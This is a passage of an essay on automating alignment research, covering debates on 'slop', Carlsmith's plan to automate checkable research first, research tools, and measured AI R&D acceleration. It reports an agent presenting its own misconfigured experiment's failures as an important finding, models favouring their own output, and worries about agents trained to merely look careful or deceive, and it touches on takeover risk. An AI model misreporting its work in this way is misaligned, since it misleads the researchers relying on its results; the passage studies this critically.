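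In the comments on the 2025 post, Clymer's main critic said Clymer had misunderstood what people mean by "slop", which is work that is bad in subtle ways and hard to tell apart from good work. The critic found language models hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms, because finding and fixing their plausible mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, as long as humans could identify such mistakes during training. The critic expected this training to produce agents that merely look careful and open-minded. Ranking them by how careful they really are would again take time and expertise.

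They also disagreed about how stable an AI's goals would be. Clymer thought developers could make AI agents much better aligned than most people are, and cited as evidence that Anthropic's model Claude seemed to care about the law. The critic didn't dispute how Claude behaved, but thought an AI could be sincerely law-abiding today without having goals that would survive years of reflection. People sometimes give up law to become monks, and the critic expected AIs to change in stranger ways because there is far less experience with them.

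Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the argument confused deferring to an AI on alignment, which requires it to be as good as human researchers, with using AI to speed up research, which doesn't. He thought AIs that could do week-long machine learning tasks but had no interesting ideas of their own might make safety work five to ten times faster, if they were cheap and quick enough.

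That is the same multiplier as Wentworth's optimistic one, but his applied only to the steps that limit progress on the hard problems. Even an infinitely fast AI would have to do 80% of the work to make the research five times faster, and 90% to make it ten times faster. The critic thought that real progress required a human to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and doubted that AI could take over that much of the work.

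Greenblatt didn't think deep understanding was necessary. He guessed that an enormous, very well-executed program of ordinary machine learning research could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic thought this estimate was too optimistic, because many of the methods would probably succeed or fail together. Neither had data to settle the disagreement, and both said they were uncertain.

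### Carlsmith: automate the checkable research first

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offered a way to start without settling that dispute. He wanted to build AIs that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and he used Leike's term for them, an "alignment MVP." He argued that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the research AIs first and then use their help. He added that humans might not be able to do it any other way.

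Carlsmith, who took the difficulty of checking seriously, distinguished between evaluating work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask whether competent physicists wrote it. Researchers rely on this kind of evaluation with one another, since they usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may have much less evidence of this about an AI. People might therefore be able to evaluate a human's research but not an equally capable AI's, which partly answers the claim that it doesn't matter who produces a solution.

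Carlsmith proposed automating experimental alignment research first, because it is easier to check than conceptual research. A lot of alignment research consists of experiments, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, and some of it can use formal methods such as mathematical proof. People mostly have to judge conceptual research by thinking about it. Once the experimental work was automated, Carlsmith would have the AIs do a huge amount of research on evaluation itself. They could test methods of supervising AI, study how training carries over to new situations, and look for ways to see inside models and detect deception. The results would help people automate the conceptual work. He called this plan a "one-two punch" in a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*.

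The experimental half of the plan is stronger. These AIs only have to match top human experts, so the checking doesn't need to withstand a superintelligence trying to defeat it. The step to conceptual work is harder to defend. Experiments can show that a checking method catches known mistakes, such as planted errors, but they show less directly whether it would catch a bad definition of "correspond" in the pointers problem, because nobody knows the right definition.

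In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith took some comfort from the fact that work on making AI more capable has evaluation problems too. He argued that these problems should also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies have every reason to solve them. A commenter replied that capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, while alignment research has only fallible human judgment. The commenter added that a company can recover from a failed attempt to make its AI more capable, but a failure of alignment might be permanent, and concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate whatever anyone does.

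If so, AI could become dangerously capable before alignment research caught up. Carlsmith recognized that even excellent AI researchers might not have enough time, and that companies might not give them enough computing power, money or staff. He therefore considered restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important, but worried that a lot of restraint, such as a long global pause, would be difficult to achieve.

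## What AI tools and agents have done for research, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the cyborgism project released a tool called Pantheon, which Nicholas Kees (2024) announced in *Pantheon Interface*. Unlike most AI products, Pantheon has the AI prompt the user. The user types thoughts one at a time, as if keeping a diary, and AI characters called daemons respond with comments and questions. Each daemon has the model list many possible responses and then narrow them down to one. The user doesn't wait for the daemons, and can branch off from any earlier thought, as in Loom.

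Pantheon's makers had planned to build the daemons from base models, which the cyborgists preferred to assistants, but this mostly failed. They found prompts that gave a base model an interesting personality, but the character collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" once the text included the user's own writing, which looked nothing like the prompt. The daemons therefore run on an ordinary chat model, and a base model only predicts the user's next thought. Pantheon's users don't have to adapt to the quirks of base models, as Loom's users did, but they also lose most of what the cyborgists had wanted base models for.

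The chat models had the opposite fault and tended to repeat the same canned replies, so the makers had the daemons favor surprising comments. One user who looked through the discarded comments thought many were better than the ones the daemons chose. This user was brainstorming and would have liked some obvious follow-up questions. One of the makers replied that they often felt the same way.

The *Pantheon Interface* team had no target use in mind. They used it themselves for brainstorming, journaling and keeping a work log, and found it especially good for getting past an empty page. They reported no test of whether it improved anyone's research. Pantheon had early users, but the team did not follow Wentworth's advice to focus on one person or a handful. In the comments, a team member said they mostly expected to move on to other projects. Vanhanen, one of the team, is now chief technology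 officer of Mosaic Labs and still works on new interfaces for language models.

In late 2024, LessWrong's staff tested a more modest tool called JargonBot. When an established author saved a draft, JargonBot used a language model to pick out terms that readers might not know and draft an explanation of each. Authors chose which explanations to show, and readers saw them by hovering over the word. In *JargonBot Beta Test* (2024), its maker argued that this differs from asking a chatbot because hovering takes under a second, so readers can do it without losing their train of thought, while asking a chatbot takes five to ten seconds. Some colleagues were less interested because they were already happy asking a chatbot.

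The maker hoped the tool would help dense technical work find readers. Understanding one such post well enough to recommend it to the whole site could take the maker five to ten hours. The original idea was to let readers hover over a symbol in an equation to see what it meant. That is close to what Wentworth wanted, since it puts on the page something a mathematician keeps in mind.

JargonBot's maker worried about filling the site with slop, and even more about later models whose errors would be too subtle to notice. Among the first complaints, one reader found the highlighted words distracting and objected to sending private drafts to an AI company, and the maker turned off automatic generation for drafts. Someone who appears to be the maker later wrote that JargonBot "notably didn't really work" and hoped to try again with a different approach. The comment also listed Wentworth's post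 on weak tools as background reading.

General-purpose assistants have many more users. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked the model to suggest directions to explore, but when working out a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

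Almost all respondents (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for the plan, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists. All three authors also have ties to OpenAI. Liao and colleagues warned that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks, as Wentworth had argued.

### Agents at the AI companies

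With all these tools, the human still does the main thinking. But by late 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies were handing whole tasks to agents.

OpenAI tried to measure the effect in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time and how many experiments they run. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

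How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At October's 46% success rate, delegating saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours on average, more than four times the 0.19 hours it saved at 23%. But if checking takes longer than about an hour and 23 minutes, delegating wastes time even at the October rate. For research that people find hard to check, even a much higher success rate might not be enough to save time.

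The average also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The heaviest users ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, compared with a median of $2,400, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

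OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents that make up for that loss multiply the output of the remaining members by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A commenter under Wentworth's post had proposed a similar choice, between nine hours without a tool and three hours with it. The survey answers are still only guesses by people who did not have to make the trade.

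Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they take people, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work overall would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would also need AI to help with the work that people still led.

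The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That would make AI's own contribution a speedup of about 1.7 times, the same as the figure implied by OpenAI's survey.

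The agreement may be a coincidence, because the METR figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against a broad reading of Wentworth's argument, in which faster coding would hardly matter because researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try. But benchmarks quickly show AI developers whether a change helped, so they can run many experiments without choosing each one carefully.

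Experimental alignment research should benefit too, since much of it consists of the same activities. Leike had expected AI to speed up both this research and the development of more powerful systems, and METR has now measured something like that for the latter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems on their own, less than a year away. He added that some bottleneck could still appear.

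### Research judgment

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier requirements, so this figure doesn't show how close they were to replacing anyone. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it. It had dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it acceptably on the first try.

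The models were good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

This is a good example of slop, and it shows why a high success rate at coding isn't enough. The experiment ran and gave results, and a reader who saw only the conclusion might have believed it. Someone who knew what to expect could catch the mistake quickly by looking at the raw output, but fewer readers would notice one in a less familiar kind of experiment.

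Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

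The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a problem for plans to have AI help people evaluate AI research, because a model may recommend its own work over something better. Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, but both involve choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about agents' judgment and "AI slop." The Rundown AI reports that they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas OpenAI asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Wentworth's joke that researchers are not short of random ideas doesn't apply to ideas like those Codex helped generate, which went into a working model.

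### Proofs and definitions

AI has improved most at proving theorems, the one task on Wentworth's list that he had said would only sometimes be handy. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day.

On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. So even in mathematics, AI can produce a lot of plausible work that turns out to be wrong. But it took a day to find the error and trace the results that relied on it, because mathematicians agree on what an error is.

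The local smoothing conjecture had been a precise statement for 35 years. Wentworth's difficulty was that he had no precise statement to prove. Long proofs often need new definitions, so an AI that can prove hard theorems is probably good at inventing some kinds of definition. The clear test of those definitions is whether they help to finish the proof. But a definition of what it means for a human concept to "correspond" to something in an AI's model could help to prove many theorems and still be the wrong one.

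A very good prover could still save time here. A researcher could write down a candidate definition and the properties it should have, then ask the prover which of them follow. If one doesn't, the prover may find a counterexample, which often suggests how to change the definition. This is more help than Wentworth expected from a prover. Suppose each candidate takes a week to think up and two weeks to test by hand, and a prover cuts the testing to a day. Each candidate then takes 8 days instead of 21, so the work goes about 2.6 times faster. If thinking up a candidate takes two months, the same prover makes the work only about 1.2 times faster.

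The researcher also has to know which properties to ask for. One of Wentworth's current questions is why people in so many fields draw technical diagrams as boxes joined by lines, like a circuit diagram. He would like to prove that this format can express any natural high-level description of a system, if that is true. A prover can't start until someone defines exactly what a natural high-level description is, and finding that definition is most of the problem.

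### Wentworth's later position

At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he and his collaborator David Lorell had estimated they needed to be three to four times more productive to be roughly on track. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times more productive, so they needed another gain of about the same size. He considered this plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from practical applications of their theory. He did not mention AI tools as a way to get there, although a gain of three to four times is well within the range he had thought in 2023 that such tools could provide.

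They had already tried once to get that feedback, by spending three to four months building an image editor based on their theory. They took the easiest and hackiest option at every turn, hoping it would work or that they would at least learn something. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake." This is one small case, but it supports his view that you learn little from quick attempts when you don't know how to interpret a failure.

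He was also unsure how much time was left. His best guess was that the excitement about the latest reasoning models was overblown. If so, dangerous self-improving AI was about ten years away, and an AI winter (a slump in progress and investment) was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected self-improving AI in two to three years. In that case, any good outcome would probably require outsourcing a lot of alignment research to AI, and the main bottleneck would be people's understanding of how to align systems much smarter than themselves.

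No AI winter came, and METR's results fit Wentworth's second scenario much better. By his own reasoning, the field probably has to outsource a lot of the work. He is therefore less opposed to Leike's plan than his 2023 posts suggest, though he still disagrees with Leike about what limits it.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) repeats that people's understanding would probably be the main bottleneck, partly because they need to tell slop from real progress. He intended to keep working on theory "until very late in the game." He thinks engineering usually works well where people already have a solid theory of the foundations, and that pure trial and error usually works badly unless a theory has already narrowed down what to try.

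He and Lorell are working on a theory of natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would all use because of how the world works. His standard example is a gas in a box. Uncertainty about the molecules' motion grows with every collision, so after a short time the only facts that help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person. If the things people care about are natural in this sense, an AI's model of the world will contain them too, and the pointers problem becomes much easier.

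Their main result is the definition of a natural latent, which is roughly a quantity that you can work out from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for all the information those parts carry about one another. In the gas, you can estimate the temperature from any small region, and once you know it, measuring one region gives you almost no further information about a distant one. Wentworth thinks this may be the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and he and Lorell are looking for the next one.

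A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought the research had made little progress, given how close Wentworth seemed to believe he was to a solution. The reader compared its approach to that of the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to very general principles, and argued that a theory of concepts should start with detailed study of particular words and work up slowly. The reader thought the definition of a natural latent lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. The reader also doubted that concepts like love and humor would be natural for an AI, since they may depend on how human minds work. But the reader said they had not followed the research closely since the summer of 2024, and elsewhere in the discussion ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

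Well-informed readers disagree about whether the main result so far on natural abstraction is a large step or a small one, and no benchmark can settle the question. So nobody can say how much faster AI has made this kind of research. METR could compare Anthropic's progress before and after its researchers began to rely on agents because there was an agreed measure of progress.

Sequent, which launched in June 2026, is pursuing alignment theory as well as experiments with scale and automation. If Wentworth is right, generating candidate theories will be the easy part, and Sequent will need people who can tell which ones are good.
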